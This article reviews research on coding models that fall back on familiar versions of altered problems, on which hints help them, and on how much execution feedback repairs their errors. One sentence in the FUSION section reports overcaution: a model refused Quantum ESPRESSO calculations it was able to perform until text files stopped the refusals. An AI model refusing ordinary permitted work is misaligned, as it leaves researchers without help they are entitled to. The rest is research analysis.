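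Models did worst on 32 altered text problems that had no solution. Without help, o1 recognised 14% of them as unsolvable and DeepSeek-R1 only 3%. Adding both the literal instruction and a solved example raised GPT-4.5's rate from 13% to 58%, but DeepSeek-R1's only to 11%. Puzzles in books and homework nearly always have an answer, so a model that expects one is also following a familiar pattern.

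### Programs that solve the original problem

Programming tests need more careful interpretation, because a program can fail for many reasons. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) took 50 problems from LeetCode, a programming exercise website, and had Claude Sonnet 4 alter them one word at a time. Some edits reversed an important word, for example by changing "maximum" to "minimum". Six models then wrote programs for the altered problems.

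The researchers ran these programs on the tests for the *original* problems, so a high pass rate can be a bad sign. For example, if the original problem asked for the maximum and the new one asks for the minimum, a program that still finds the maximum will pass.

| What the program does | Result on the original tests |
|---|---|
| Solves the original problem and ignores the change | Pass |
| Solves the altered problem, which happens to have the same answers | Pass |
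| Solves the altered problem, which has different answers | Fail |
| Contains a mistake that affects the answers | Fail |

After edits that reversed a word, 46% of programs still passed the original tests. Ismailov and Asanova count the other 54% as cases where the model reacted to the change. Some of these programs probably solved the altered problem, but others may have been wrong for unrelated reasons, since models also failed 8–15% of the problems before any edits. The share that solved the altered problem could therefore be well below half. New tests for each altered problem would have shown how many did.

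Some models may have followed the function's name instead of the description. They received the first lines of the program, including its original name, which could conflict with the description. For example, a function named `findMax` might have a description that calls for the minimum. When the researchers replaced the name with the neutral word "solved", the share of programs that passed the original tests fell from 46% to 34%. In a separate experiment, they gradually deleted words from the description. With the name in place, about 85% of programs still passed, close to the rate with the full text, so the models very probably recognised the problem.

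Another kind of edit replaced ordinary words with obscure technical ones. One problem asked for the number of segments in a text, where a segment is an unbroken run of "non-space characters". The edits changed "characters" to "phonemes" (units of sound) and then to "morphemes" (units of meaning). All six models still split the text at the spaces, which Ismailov and Asanova treat as a failure to adapt. That seems too harsh, because the new wording doesn't change where the spaces are, so the original program is a reasonable answer to an odd request.

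*UniCode* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem with the tests by creating new ones for each altered task. It changed programming problems in five ways: retelling the story, changing a rule, making the input much larger, chaining several steps together, and combining ideas from different problems. Scores fell by 31.2% on average. Some models handled a new story well, but all did much worse when the logic changed.

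The longest increasing subsequence is the longest series of growing numbers that one can pick from a list without changing their order. In the list 3, 5, 5, 8, it is 3, 5, 8. A typical rule change is to require only that the numbers never decrease, which makes the answer 3, 5, 5, 8. In a simple program, this only means replacing ">" with "≥", so a model that writes the standard version will be almost right.

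Zheng and colleagues use the term "seed-problem regression" for models returning to the logic of the original problem. One original problem was to choose numbers from a list so that their product is as large as possible. The list had at most 13 numbers, so there were at most $2^{13} = 8{,}192$ ways to choose, and a computer can try them all. The new version has up to 200 numbers and requires choosing exactly $K$ of them. With 200 numbers and $K = 100$, there are about $9 \times 10^{58}$ ways to choose, but some models still wrote programs that try every one.

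A better program goes through the list once and keeps only the largest and smallest products so far for each count of chosen numbers. It needs the smallest because a negative product can become the largest when multiplied by another negative number. This takes at most about $200 \times 200 = 40{,}000$ steps.

The example is consistent with models reusing a familiar solution, but a programmer who had never seen the original might also start by trying every combination. The paper describes individual cases and doesn't report how often models reuse familiar solutions. Chaining steps and combining ideas also make problems harder, so the 31.2% drop doesn't measure how often models returned to the original logic.

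A familiar method can also be a ready-made function. To fit a straight line to data in Python, most programmers call `LinearRegression` from a library named scikit-learn. Liu, Ma and colleagues, in *ARBench*, barred such shortcuts in 300 machine-learning tasks. For a straight line, a model could instead use the formula

$$\theta = (X^T X)^{-1} X^T y$$

where $X$ contains the input data, $y$ the values to predict, and $\theta$ the coefficients of the line. For the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), the result is an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. Models could use NumPy, a library for basic operations with matrices, but not a function that did the whole job.

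The best model, o4-mini, solved 66% of the tasks, including most of the easy ones, but every model solved fewer than 30% of the hard ones. Liu and colleagues conclude that models do well with library functions but struggle without them. However, they didn't run the same tasks with the libraries allowed, so the benchmark doesn't measure how much the libraries help.

The familiar-version account also explains these results less well than it explains the others. Many of the tasks in this group came from textbooks and popular collections of algorithms written from scratch, which models may well have seen in training. The group's reference solutions averaged 62 lines, compared with 16 for the rest, and length alone makes a program harder to get right. A program that used a forbidden library also failed, even if its algorithm was sound.

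### Other explanations

Missing knowledge probably explains some of the failures in UniCode and ARBench, but it doesn't explain the earlier test results well. GPT-4 could count in base 9. Thimmaiah and colleagues also tested whether models could read formal rules by asking them to match each rule with a plain English description. Most models did this almost perfectly, even with the swapped symbols. So a model could recognise that a rule turned "+" into subtraction and still add when it ran the program.

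Ambiguous requests better explain some of the LeetCode results, where the function's name contradicted the description. People who use coding agents often create the same conflict when they change a specification but leave old names and comments in the code. But ambiguity can't explain the results with swapped symbols, because the formal rules define exactly what each symbol does.

Limited attention to detail is harder to separate from reliance on the familiar version, because both can contribute to the same mistake. A model that overlooks a changed word will usually fill in what it has seen most often. But inattention alone would not explain why GPT-4 added better in base 16 than in base 11, since the prompt stated the base in both cases. The likely reason is that base 16 was more familiar.

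Correcting apparent mistakes is often sensible, because a model that took every slip literally would be annoying to use. In the calculation with Bayes' rule, a strange word is weak evidence for the variant if people often write it by accident, so the common version can be the best guess. But scientists often depart from the common version on purpose. Entering 0 for a neutron's particle number in the zirconium calculation looks like a mistake, but it gives the right radius.

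### Does the effect shrink in stronger models?

In the 2024 tests, models that did better on ordinary tasks usually did better on the altered ones too. One exception was a test in which Wu and colleagues reversed all four compass directions and asked for the positions of objects. GPT-4 dropped from 98% to 9%, while the generally weaker PaLM-2 rose from 84% to 91%. One possible reason is that larger models sometimes rely more on what they have learned when it conflicts with the task.

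On RoR-Bench, strong models did somewhat better than weak ones on the altered problems, but none of the 2025 models exceeded 30% without help. The strong models' scores also fell further because they had done so well on the original problems. DeepSeek-R1 lost 64 points, while the small model Qwen-2.5-7B lost 22.

The results with swapped symbols are more encouraging. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the new meanings almost perfectly in short programs, where several other reasoning models failed nearly every time. But it had trouble with large programs, which suggests that as models improve, the problem may disappear from short tasks before long ones. In *UniCode*, the performance of even o4-mini, one of the strongest models tested, fell by 37% when the input became much larger.

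None of these studies tested a model released after 2025, so we can't tell from them how strong the effect is in GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. The MOOSE benchmark did include the newer GPT-6 Sol, but when that model departed from the requests, it may not have been falling back on a more common version. A more direct test would repeat the comparison between swapped and new symbols, using programs long enough to challenge current models.

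## Which hints help a model to apply a method correctly?

A model that uses the familiar version of a method may still know the right one, and a hint can help show whether it does. A hint is information about the problem or the method from someone who knows more than the model can learn by running its own code. Hints differ in how much of the answer they contain. The zirconium calculation, in which FRESCO and the Koning-Delaroche potential use different radius rules, can illustrate four kinds of hint.

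| Kind of hint | Example |
|---|---|
| A sign that something is wrong | "The radii in your input file are wrong." |
| The relevant principle | "Koning and Delaroche calculate the radius from the target nucleus alone." |
| The method in full | "Enter 0 for the projectile's particle number, so that FRESCO drops the extra term." |
| A verified working example | An input file that already gives the right result for a similar calculation |

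If a model corrects the file after being told only that the radii are wrong, it must have known both rules or been able to work them out, but it hadn't applied them. If it corrects the file only after getting the full instruction, it may not have known the rules, and following the instruction doesn't show that it now understands the reason for it.

Even a vague hint reveals to the model that there is an error, which someone had to notice first. A model may also succeed on a second attempt by luck, so a fair test compares second attempts with and without the hint.

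### General remarks from a tutor

*Can Language Models Solve Olympiad Programming?* (Shi, Tang and colleagues, 2024) included an early test of vague hints, using problems from the USA Computing Olympiad, a programming contest. GPT-4 solved 8.7% of 307 problems on its first attempt, and GPT-3.5 solved 0.6%. Shi, Tang and colleagues then picked 15 problems, 13 of them from the easiest level, that neither model had solved with any of the automatic methods tried.

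A human tutor who had the solutions helped each model. The tutor could mention general concepts or data structures, walk through a sample input and output, and say briefly where the code went wrong, but could not give the correct algorithm, point to the exact faulty lines, or explain the problem or what the model had misunderstood. A model could write up to five programs in a session but run only one, and it had three attempts at each problem.

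GPT-4 solved 13 of the 15 problems and GPT-3.5 solved none. On one problem, GPT-4 first tried a heap, a data structure for quickly finding the smallest or largest item, and found the right strategy after the tutor told it not to use one. GPT-3.5 made changes unrelated to the feedback, and on another problem even an explanation of the key idea didn't help. It apparently lacked the ability that the hints were meant to bring out.

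Some of the hints were quite specific. In one problem, a farmer who starts at position $x$ looks for a cow by walking to $x+1$, then $x-2$, then $x+4$, and so on. GPT-4 tended to measure each move from the farmer's current position instead of the starting point. If the farmer starts at 3 and the cow is at 6, the correct distance is $1+3+5=9$, but GPT-4's method gives $1+2+4=7$. The tutor pointed this out, although the rules seem to prohibit such an explanation, and GPT-4 then wrote a correct program. Tutors who knew the solution could also judge which program was worth running. The 13 successes therefore overstate how much the hint "your algorithm is wrong" helps by itself.

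Shi and colleagues also tested hints that a program selected automatically, either a textbook chapter or similar problems with their solutions.

| Added to the prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.6% | 8.7% |
| A textbook chapter | 2.0% | 10.3% |
| Similar problems with solutions | 5.5% | 14.3% |
| Both | 6.8% | 12.5% |

GPT-3.5 gained nothing from the tutor, but solved about nine times as many problems when it could see similar solutions. The two tests used different problems, so the results are only roughly comparable. Still, a weak model can plausibly reuse working code more easily than it can act on criticism. Giving GPT-4 the chapter as well as the solved problems lowered its score, perhaps because it made the prompt very long.

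### A reminder to simplify first

Some hints supply a principle without saying how to apply it. Gaonkar, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *SciML Agents*, tested such a hint on differential equations, which describe how a quantity changes. An equation is stiff if part of its solution changes so fast that a simple solver has to take tiny steps to remain stable. An example is

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = -1000\,y$$

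If $y$ starts at 1, it should drop almost to zero within a hundredth of a second. An explicit solver calculates the next value directly from the current one. The simplest kind, with a step of $h$ seconds, multiplies $y$ by $1 - 1000h$ at each step. For $h = 0.01$ this factor is −9, so the solver produces 1, −9, 81, −729 and so on. An implicit solver puts the unknown next value into the equation and solves for it. The simplest kind divides $y$ by $1 + 1000h = 11$ at each step, so $y$ shrinks as it should. Implicit solvers need more work per step, so explicit ones are the better choice for equations that aren't stiff.

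Gaonkar and colleagues wrote equations that look stiff but aren't. The following equation works in the same way:

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = \left[1000\left(\sin\left(t + \tfrac{\pi}{2}\right) - \cos t\right) - 1\right] y$$

The sine term equals $\cos t$, so the part multiplied by 1000 is zero and only $dy/dt = -y$ remains. Models had to choose between an explicit and an implicit solver. Both versions of the prompt explained which solver suits which kind of equation and asked for step-by-step analysis. The guided version also told the model to simplify the equation first and gave rough numerical limits for stiffness. The table shows the results for equations with trigonometric terms.

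| Model | Unguided | Guided |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 22% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 17% | 57% |
| Llama 2 7B | 2% | 0% |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning mode | 100% | 100% |

The guided prompt contains no trigonometry, so if GPT-4.1 simplified the equations, it must have already learned the identities. Llama 2 probably couldn't simplify the equations, and Qwen3 in reasoning mode didn't need the reminder.

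However, the correct answer was "explicit solver" for every equation in this set. A model that always gave this answer would have scored 100% without simplifying anything. The guided prompt used the word "stiff" only for very large negative values, which may have made models more likely to answer "explicit" in general. To rule this out, the set would have to include equations that look non-stiff but are stiff.

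### The method in full

Programming contests often publish editorials, which explain the algorithm for each problem in words. *Idea First, Code Later* (Hadhoud, Elsetohy et al., 2026) used these editorials to test what models can do once they have the right method. The study gave 19 models 83 contest problems under three conditions. Each model had one attempt and couldn't run its code.

| Model | Problem only | After writing its own editorial | With an expert's editorial |
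|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 19 models | 23% | 23% | 38% |
| GPT-5 | 67% | 69% | 83% |
| o3 | 52% | 46% | 64% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29% | 46% | 43% |

The expert editorials helped a lot, which means many failures came from not finding a suitable algorithm. But even when given the algorithm, the average model failed to solve 62% of the problems, and GPT-5 failed to solve 17%. Hadhoud and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to implementation. Some may instead come from gaps in the editorials, which experts write for people who can fill in routine details.

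Having a model write its own editorial first made little difference on average, since the model's plan adds no outside information. It helped DeepSeek-R1 but hurt o3, and a flawed plan can commit a model to the wrong approach. *SkillsBench* (2026) found a larger effect with skills, which are folders of instructions and examples for an agent. Curated skills raised scores by 18 to 25 percentage points, while skills that agents wrote for themselves lowered them by 8 to 12, in the three set-ups that tested both.

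### Five levels of information

A published method can also leave out things that no amount of skill would reveal. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, had agents reproduce 72 coefficients from a 2014 study of whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. They used Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5, at five levels of information:

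1. The research question.
2. A description of the statistical model as well.
3. The published results as well.
4. The original code as well.
5. Everything, including the full paper and access to the web.

The paper is inconsistent about whether the lowest level also included part of the methods. The instructions for the first three levels contained some details missing from the published study, such as which survey column held each answer.

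At the lowest level, Claude Code got the direction and statistical significance right for 69% of the coefficients and Codex for 78%. The description of the model raised these figures to 93% and 98%. But Claude Code matched the published numbers to three decimal places for fewer than 1% of the coefficients at each of the first three levels. Codex reached 39% when it had the published results, perhaps because in some runs it found the original software's estimation routine and way of rounding. With the original code, both agents reproduced the numbers exactly.

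Alizadeh and colleagues traced the mismatches they inspected mainly to choices that the original researchers hadn't documented. In the 1996 survey, for example, a household income of 999,996 meant that the person hadn't answered. The researchers also didn't report how they had grouped levels of education. Different reasonable choices changed the sample by up to about 1,000 people. An agent can't work out which choices the researchers made just because it is reminded to be careful, so someone has to supply them. But an agent that has the original code can run it, and its perfect score is then weak evidence that it understands the method.

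### When scientific guidance misleads

Scientifically correct guidance does not always help. *SWE-bench Science* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, August 2026) introduced a benchmark in which agents repair or extend real scientific software. Its 119 tasks come from 98 software projects in 20 fields, and the programs average about 80,000 lines. An agent can run the public tests while it works, but it solves a task only if its changes also pass every hidden test.

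Claude Opus 5 solved the most tasks (47.9%), followed by DeepSeek-V4-Pro (42.0%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (40.3%). The weakest of the eight agents, which used Qwen3.5-397B, solved 14.3%. Opus 5 averaged 97% on the public tests, so most of its failed repairs looked successful until the hidden tests were run. Xu and colleagues assigned each failure to one of four mechanisms.

| Failure mechanism | What went wrong | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | All eight agents |
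|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge or abstraction | The repair used a wrong or incomplete concept or definition | 24 | 18 | 177 |
| Surface-level repair | The repair removed the visible symptom but not its cause | 2 | 13 | 98 |
| Incomplete repair or integration | One part was right but didn't work properly with the rest of the software | 21 | 21 | 211 |
| Failure to generalise | The repair worked for the case shown but not for others that follow the same principle | 11 | 19 | 153 |

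In four other Opus 5 failures, the run or its evaluation didn't finish properly. Many failures probably had more than one cause, so the counts are approximate. Still, only about 28% of the classified failures came mainly from missing or mistaken scientific knowledge, which limits how much scientific hints could help.

For 91 of the tasks, Xu and colleagues could separate the scientific guidance (principles, equations, expected properties, diagnoses and suggested repair strategies) from the rest of the material. They ran two agents on these tasks with and without the guidance. Both versions had the same code, public tests and definitions needed to understand the task.

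| | GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Solved without guidance | 33 (36.3%) | 15 (16.5%) |
| Solved with guidance | 29 (31.9%) | 21 (23.1%) |
| Solved only without guidance | 12 | 3 |
| Solved only with guidance | 8 | 9 |

The guidance seems to have helped the weaker model and hurt the stronger one, but the evidence is weak. If guidance made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 8 would occur about half the time, and one at least as uneven as 9 to 3 about 15% of the time. Xu and colleagues don't claim statistical significance. GPT-5.6 Sol solved fewer tasks completely with guidance, but its average score on the hidden tests rose slightly, from 73.2% to 74.1%.

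In individual cases, guidance helped when it supplied a constraint that the agent couldn't learn from the code, such as how the result should behave in a limiting case or which coordinates have to agree. It did harm when the agent settled on the supplied explanation too early or applied it too widely. This is a form of anchoring, in which the first idea received has too much influence on later decisions.

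One of the tasks shows how both could happen. A navigation program calculates a receiver's position from satellite signals. A signal takes about 0.07 seconds to arrive, and in that time the Earth's rotation moves a receiver at the equator by about 30 metres. An agent that overlooks this needs to be told the principle. But the repaired program also has to accept satellite positions from a simulator, and an agent that has just read about the rotation might correct those too, even if they don't need it. Testing the repair on both kinds of input would reveal the mistake. Guidance is therefore riskier when the agent relies on it instead of testing it against the program's behaviour.

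*When Context Hurts* (2026), a study of how agents explore software designs, proposes that supplied material makes agents consider an alternative when they would otherwise all have chosen the standard solution. When they would have explored on their own, they latch on to the material and explore less. The study was about the variety of designs, not their correctness, but its explanation fits models' habit of falling back on familiar methods. A hint should be most useful where that habit leads a model to use the wrong version of a method.

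### Stating which convention takes priority

Existing code can act as an unintended hint. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent or Intent?*, asked agents to add a function to a small web program. The tests accepted either of two options, such as returning a task's number as the integer 1 or as the text "1". Without examples to follow, all four models preferred the same option. When the existing code consistently used the other, the agents followed the code in 359 of 360 trials.

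The researchers then tried to make agents depart from the existing code. In 60 trials without guidance, no agent did. A code example of the desired option worked in 38 of 60 trials, and a written rule worked in 59 of 60. The rule named the option and gave it precedence over the existing code, whereas the example only showed the option. The rule may therefore have worked better because it stated the priority, not because it used words instead of code. The options were trivial to implement, so the test shows how to make an agent choose a convention, but not whether it can apply a difficult one.

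General advice seems to help much less. Many programmers keep a file with their code that gives instructions to agents, often named AGENTS.md. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) found that agents usually followed the instructions and did more testing and exploring, but didn't solve significantly more tasks. It recommends including only specific instructions that add to what the code shows. In a smaller test on two difficult tasks, *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) found that a project's real instruction file never turned a failure into a success.

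### FUSION's verified inputs

Lei's FUSION applies specific guidance to conventions in nuclear physics. It provides skills for twenty physics programs, and each skill gives the agent three main safeguards:

1. The agent starts from a verified input file, choosing the one closest to the new problem, and never writes one from memory.
2. It reads a list of the program's known failures. For example, TALYS, a program for nuclear reactions, reports a normal exit even after a fatal error.
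3. It has to reproduce a known result to a stated precision before it reports a new one. The FRESCO skill reproduces 15 quantities from nine of the program's official examples.

In the zirconium run, the agent also read the parameters from Koning's own program instead of recalling them. The skill thus supplied a working example and specific warnings, so we can't tell from this run whether the model would have noticed the conflicting radius rules by itself. Huang's two text files for Quantum ESPRESSO, by contrast, mainly stopped a model from refusing calculations it could already do.

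Lei stresses that a benchmark shows that the program works as installed and that the agent can operate it, but not that the model and parameters suit the new problem. If the program contains a physics error, its official results contain the same error, so matching them would not reveal it. FRESCO could also reproduce its nine examples perfectly, and the agent could still enter 1 for the neutron in the new calculation, which would make every radius too large. The verified input and the warning about conventions protect against that mistake.

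The skills can contain errors too. A review of the skill for SMASH, a program that simulates collisions between heavy nuclei, found 19 defects in its first round, and later rounds found new ones that the repairs had introduced. To find the 30 defects, reviewers had to run the scripts on a second machine, switch off safeguards one at a time or run SMASH itself, because reading alone revealed none of them.

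Giving a model a ready-made program to run a check may help only slightly more than describing the check well. In *Rules to Tools*, Ning, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek Flash agents repair faulty programs from SciCode. All the agents received the same written checks, which specified the inputs to try and the permitted error, and some also received a program that ran the checks. Each group attempted 15 repairs twice. Agents with only the written checks fully repaired the program in 26 of 30 attempts, and agents that also had the checking program did so in 29. On 12 other tasks, each group succeeded in 13 of 24 attempts. Because every agent had the written checks, the experiment doesn't measure how much those checks helped.

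Nobody has yet compared agents with and without FUSION on the same calculations. Lei uses it daily, but independent users had not tested it by late October 2026. Lei considers the most useful feedback to be an example of a calculation that passed a skill's checks but was physically wrong.

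## How many errors does feedback from running the code repair?

Running the code helps models fix most crashes but far fewer wrong numbers, and much of the improvement comes from having more attempts. A coding agent writes a program, runs it, compares the output with the expected result and revises the program if the two differ. It repeats this until the output is right or it reaches a limit on attempts.

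How much the agent learns depends on how the program failed. After a crash, the error message usually includes the line and the type of mistake. After a timeout, the agent knows only that the program was too slow or got stuck. If the program prints an energy of −3.1 and the right answer is −4.2, the agent needs a reference value to notice the error, and even then the two numbers don't show where the mistake is.

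### Early studies of self-repair

In *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023) had models run their programs, explain them in words and then correct them. Accuracy rose by up to 12% on tasks that came with tests, and by 2–3% on database queries without tests. The researchers also reported that models that debugged their programs could match or beat models that generated more than ten times as many programs without debugging.

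In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) counted each repair as another program the model had to write, and compared repair with writing the same total number of programs from scratch. Repair improved GPT-4's results on a set of programming problems by at most 8%, and in some settings it did worse than starting again. Repairing many drafts once worked better than repairing a few drafts repeatedly. Ten first drafts with one repair each gave a pass rate 5% higher than 20 fresh programs. Two drafts with ten repairs each gave a rate 3% lower than 22 fresh programs.

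Poor diagnosis of errors seemed to limit how many programs the models repaired. GPT-3.5 repaired more programs when GPT-4 explained the errors, and GPT-4's rate of successful repairs rose from 33% to 53% when people, rather than GPT-4, wrote the explanations. Of GPT-4's 80 explanations, 32 were obviously inaccurate, compared with seven of the 80 that people wrote.

### Ten attempts at a quantum solver

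These programming problems came with tests. In *Can LLMs Solve Science or Just Write Code?* (May 2026), Baresi, Bianculli and colleagues tried the loop on scientific programs that have to produce an accurate number. Models wrote quantum solvers, which use a quantum algorithm to calculate a property of a physical system. The method, Q-SAGE, also runs a classical solver, a conventional program that finds the answer by trusted means. An attempt succeeds if the two results agree within a set tolerance. Otherwise the model receives its program's output or error message and tries again, with up to ten attempts in all.

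The study tested five models released between August 2025 and February 2026: GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2, gpt-oss-120b and two versions of Qwen3-Coder. The problems came from five families, with four instances each. Each model had ten runs on every instance with each of two kinds of feedback, for a total of 400 runs per family. The table gives the share of runs that had succeeded after one, five and ten attempts.

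| Problem family | What the program calculates | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxCut | The split of a network into two groups with the most links between them | 25.3% | 80.3% | 90.5% |
| Ising model in a transverse field | The lowest energy of a set of tiny magnets | 29.5% | 78.5% | 88% |
| Hydrogen molecule | Its lowest energy at different bond lengths | 12.8% | 26.3% | 29% |
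| Schwinger model | How a simplified system of charged particles changes over time | 0.5% | 5.5% | 9% |
| Fermi-Hubbard model | The lowest energy of electrons hopping between sites in a crystal | 0% | 0.5% | 2.8% |

The Ising and Fermi-Hubbard programs used the same algorithm, the variational quantum eigensolver. It prepares a trial state from adjustable settings, calculates the energy, and changes the settings until the energy stops falling. So a difference in knowledge of the algorithm can't explain the large difference in success.

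The Fermi-Hubbard model is harder to translate into qubits, the quantum version of bits, than the Ising model. Each magnet in the Ising model needs one qubit, with 0 for up and 1 for down, so six magnets have $2^6 = 64$ basic states. A site in the Fermi-Hubbard model can be empty, hold one electron of either spin, or hold one of each. These four possibilities take two qubits per site, so six sites have $4^6 = 4{,}096$ basic states.

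The program also has to reverse the sign of the quantum state when two electrons are exchanged, because qubits don't follow this rule by themselves. In a common translation, the program numbers the places an electron can occupy and multiplies a hop past $k$ other electrons in that numbering by $(-1)^k$. A program that omits this factor can still run and print an energy, but for a different system. The program must also keep the number of electrons fixed while it searches for the lowest energy.

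In half of the runs, the models also received the right answer after each failed attempt. This made no significant difference, perhaps because the models can't tell from a single number which sign or setting is wrong. With only four instances per family, the comparison could also have missed a moderate effect.

Both versions of Baresi and colleagues' experiment used the classical solver to reject wrong results, so a model that wasn't given the right answer was still told when its own was wrong. Without the solver, a program that ran and printed a wrong energy could have ended the loop. The experiment therefore doesn't support their conclusion that developers may get correct programs in a few attempts even without a reference answer.

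### From crashes to wrong numbers

Baresi and colleagues also classified the failed attempts. The table below combines their figures for all five families. The remaining failures were mostly crashes, caused for example by missing software or misused library functions.

| Model | Failed attempts | Wrong number | Timeout | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1,562 | 36% | 44% | 79% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 2,592 | 42% | 5% | 46% |
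| gpt-oss-120b | 2,794 | 19% | 25% | 44% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 3,019 | 22% | 9% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2,983 | 4% | 11% | 15% |

When GPT-5.2, the strongest of the five models, failed, its program usually ran but gave a wrong number or took too long. On Fermi-Hubbard, 75% of its failures were timeouts, although the time limit there was 50 minutes instead of the usual five. On the Ising model, however, wrong numbers and timeouts made up only 40% of its 45 failures. DeepSeek-V3.2 often failed simply because it mixed explanations into its code despite instructions not to.

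A model can give fewer wrong numbers than another even when they make up a larger share of its failures. On the hydrogen molecule, GPT-5.2 gave wrong numbers in 39 attempts, which were 91% of its failures, while Qwen3-Coder-480B gave them in 621, which were 87% of its failures. Across all five families, GPT-5.2 gave fewer wrong numbers than either Qwen model but about four times as many as DeepSeek-V3.2, most of whose failed programs crashed instead.

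*CodePDE* (Li, Marwah and colleagues, 2025) found a similar limit in programs that solve the equations of heat, flow and waves. On average over 16 models, 41% of programs ran without crashing at first, and 84% after up to four rounds of debugging. The models then received the size of their programs' numerical error and tried to reduce it. The best results were more accurate than the experts' reference solvers on four of the five equations, but on the fifth, which describes substances that react and spread, every model's solver remained less accurate.

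Feedback on the size of the error seems to have helped Li and colleagues' models more than the right answer helped the models in Q-SAGE. This may be because many of the programs Li and colleagues' models wrote already worked approximately, so a model could see whether a finer grid or a better formula reduced the error. *KernelBench* (2025), a test of code for graphics processors, reports that feedback was especially good at removing execution errors, and that almost all the programs still failing at the end failed because their results were wrong. It suggests that messages about wrong results contain less detail than messages about crashes.

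### Would independent attempts have done as well?

Q-SAGE compared ten attempts with a single one, so its figures combine the effect of feedback with the effect of trying again. Suppose a model ignores all feedback and has the same chance $p$ of success each time. The chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, which researchers call pass@k, is then

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

The gains from feedback don't by themselves show that the models learned from it, because five independent attempts without feedback would succeed at similar or higher rates. For the Ising model, where a single attempt succeeds with probability $p = 0.295$, at least one of five would succeed $1 - 0.705^5 = 83\%$ of the time, compared with 78.5% in the experiment with feedback. The same formula gives 77% for MaxCut, where the measured rate was 80.3%. In *CodePDE*, 41% of programs ran at first, so the formula gives 93% after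 five attempts, compared with a measured 84%.

However, the formula overstates how often independent attempts would succeed, because success rates differ between models and between instances. If half of the Ising runs had a 59% chance of success on each attempt and the other half had no chance, the average would still be 29.5%, but only 49% of runs would succeed within five attempts. Compared with that figure, feedback would look very useful.

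For the hydrogen molecule, the formula gives a 50% success rate after five attempts, nearly twice the 26.3% observed with feedback, which would suggest that feedback did harm. But GPT-5.2 had only 43 failed attempts on this family, while every other model had at least 670. If all the first-attempt successes were GPT-5.2's, its first-attempt success rate was 64% and the other models' was zero. At least one of five independent attempts would then succeed in about 20% of all runs, less than with feedback.

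The Fermi-Hubbard results show a small sign that the models learned from feedback. Of the 11 successful runs, none succeeded on the first attempt, two succeeded by the fifth, and nine succeeded later. If the chance of success were the same on each attempt, the successes should have been spread about evenly. Eleven runs are too few to be sure, and a direct test would give the same models ten fresh attempts at the same problems without feedback.

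### Comparisons at equal cost

Other researchers have compared revising with feedback to making independent attempts, mostly on short programming tasks. In *RLEF*, Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024) gave models three attempts at problems from programming contests. GPT-4o solved 24.3% with feedback and 25.3% with independent attempts. *What Makes Large Language Models Reason in (Multi-Turn) Code Generation?* (2024) also found that revising was sometimes worse than starting over, because the revised programs were less varied.

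Gehring and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 70B to use feedback by rewarding it when its final program passed all the tests. Training raised the share of problems it solved from 27.4% to 40.1% with feedback, and from 26.2% to 30.3% with independent attempts. When the researchers replaced the real feedback with the output of a faulty program for an unrelated problem, the trained models repaired far fewer errors. This is good evidence that the models used the content of the feedback, and that a model can learn to do so.

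Small models without such training may even do worse when they see their mistakes. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) tested versions of Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), allowing up to eight retries on each of 378 short Python tasks. As controls, some retries repeated the original task without mentioning the failed program, and others showed the program but said only that it was wrong.

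| What the model saw on a retry | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original task only | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Also its failed program and a notice that it was wrong | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| Also its failed program and the test output | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| The same, with an instruction to explain the error first | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

Test output seems to help the smallest model, which scores 12 points higher with it than on a single attempt, but 6 points lower than with fresh attempts. Verma attributes this loss to anchoring. Models that saw their failed program wrote a nearly identical one in 33–68% of retries, compared with 2–14% when they started afresh. The loss was smaller in models whose first attempts were better, and for the largest model the differences were too small to be significant.

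*Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) compared three ways of retrying 290 cases in which a small model had already failed eight times. The model solved 26 when it started afresh, 8 when it was shown its failed program, and 26 when it was shown the failed program along with facts from the test run. The facts helped, but only enough to offset the harm from showing the failed program.

Larger models do better, but their results vary widely. *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared four models on 40 programming tasks. The best and worst models were 11 points apart with five independent attempts, but 52 points apart when they instead received details of the failed tests after each attempt. Choosing a model by its independent attempts gave an expected success rate of 71% with feedback, while choosing by three attempts with feedback gave 97% and cost less. But such test details can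 include the expected outputs, which a scientist with a new problem doesn't have.

In *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026) tested models on contest problems from the website Codeforces. The models gained 18 points over ten attempts with no outside feedback, and 35 points with remarks from the best available teacher model, so about half of the larger gain would have come from trying again.

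Agents may not need to run the code for some repairs. In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to fix 200 bugs in established Python software. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2 fixed 1.25 percentage points more of the bugs when they could run the project's code freely than when they could not, but the difference was not significant. Most of their failed repairs had passed the checks the agents chose themselves. These bugs came with written descriptions and often took the agents only one edit, so the result may not apply to a new simulation whose answer is unknown.

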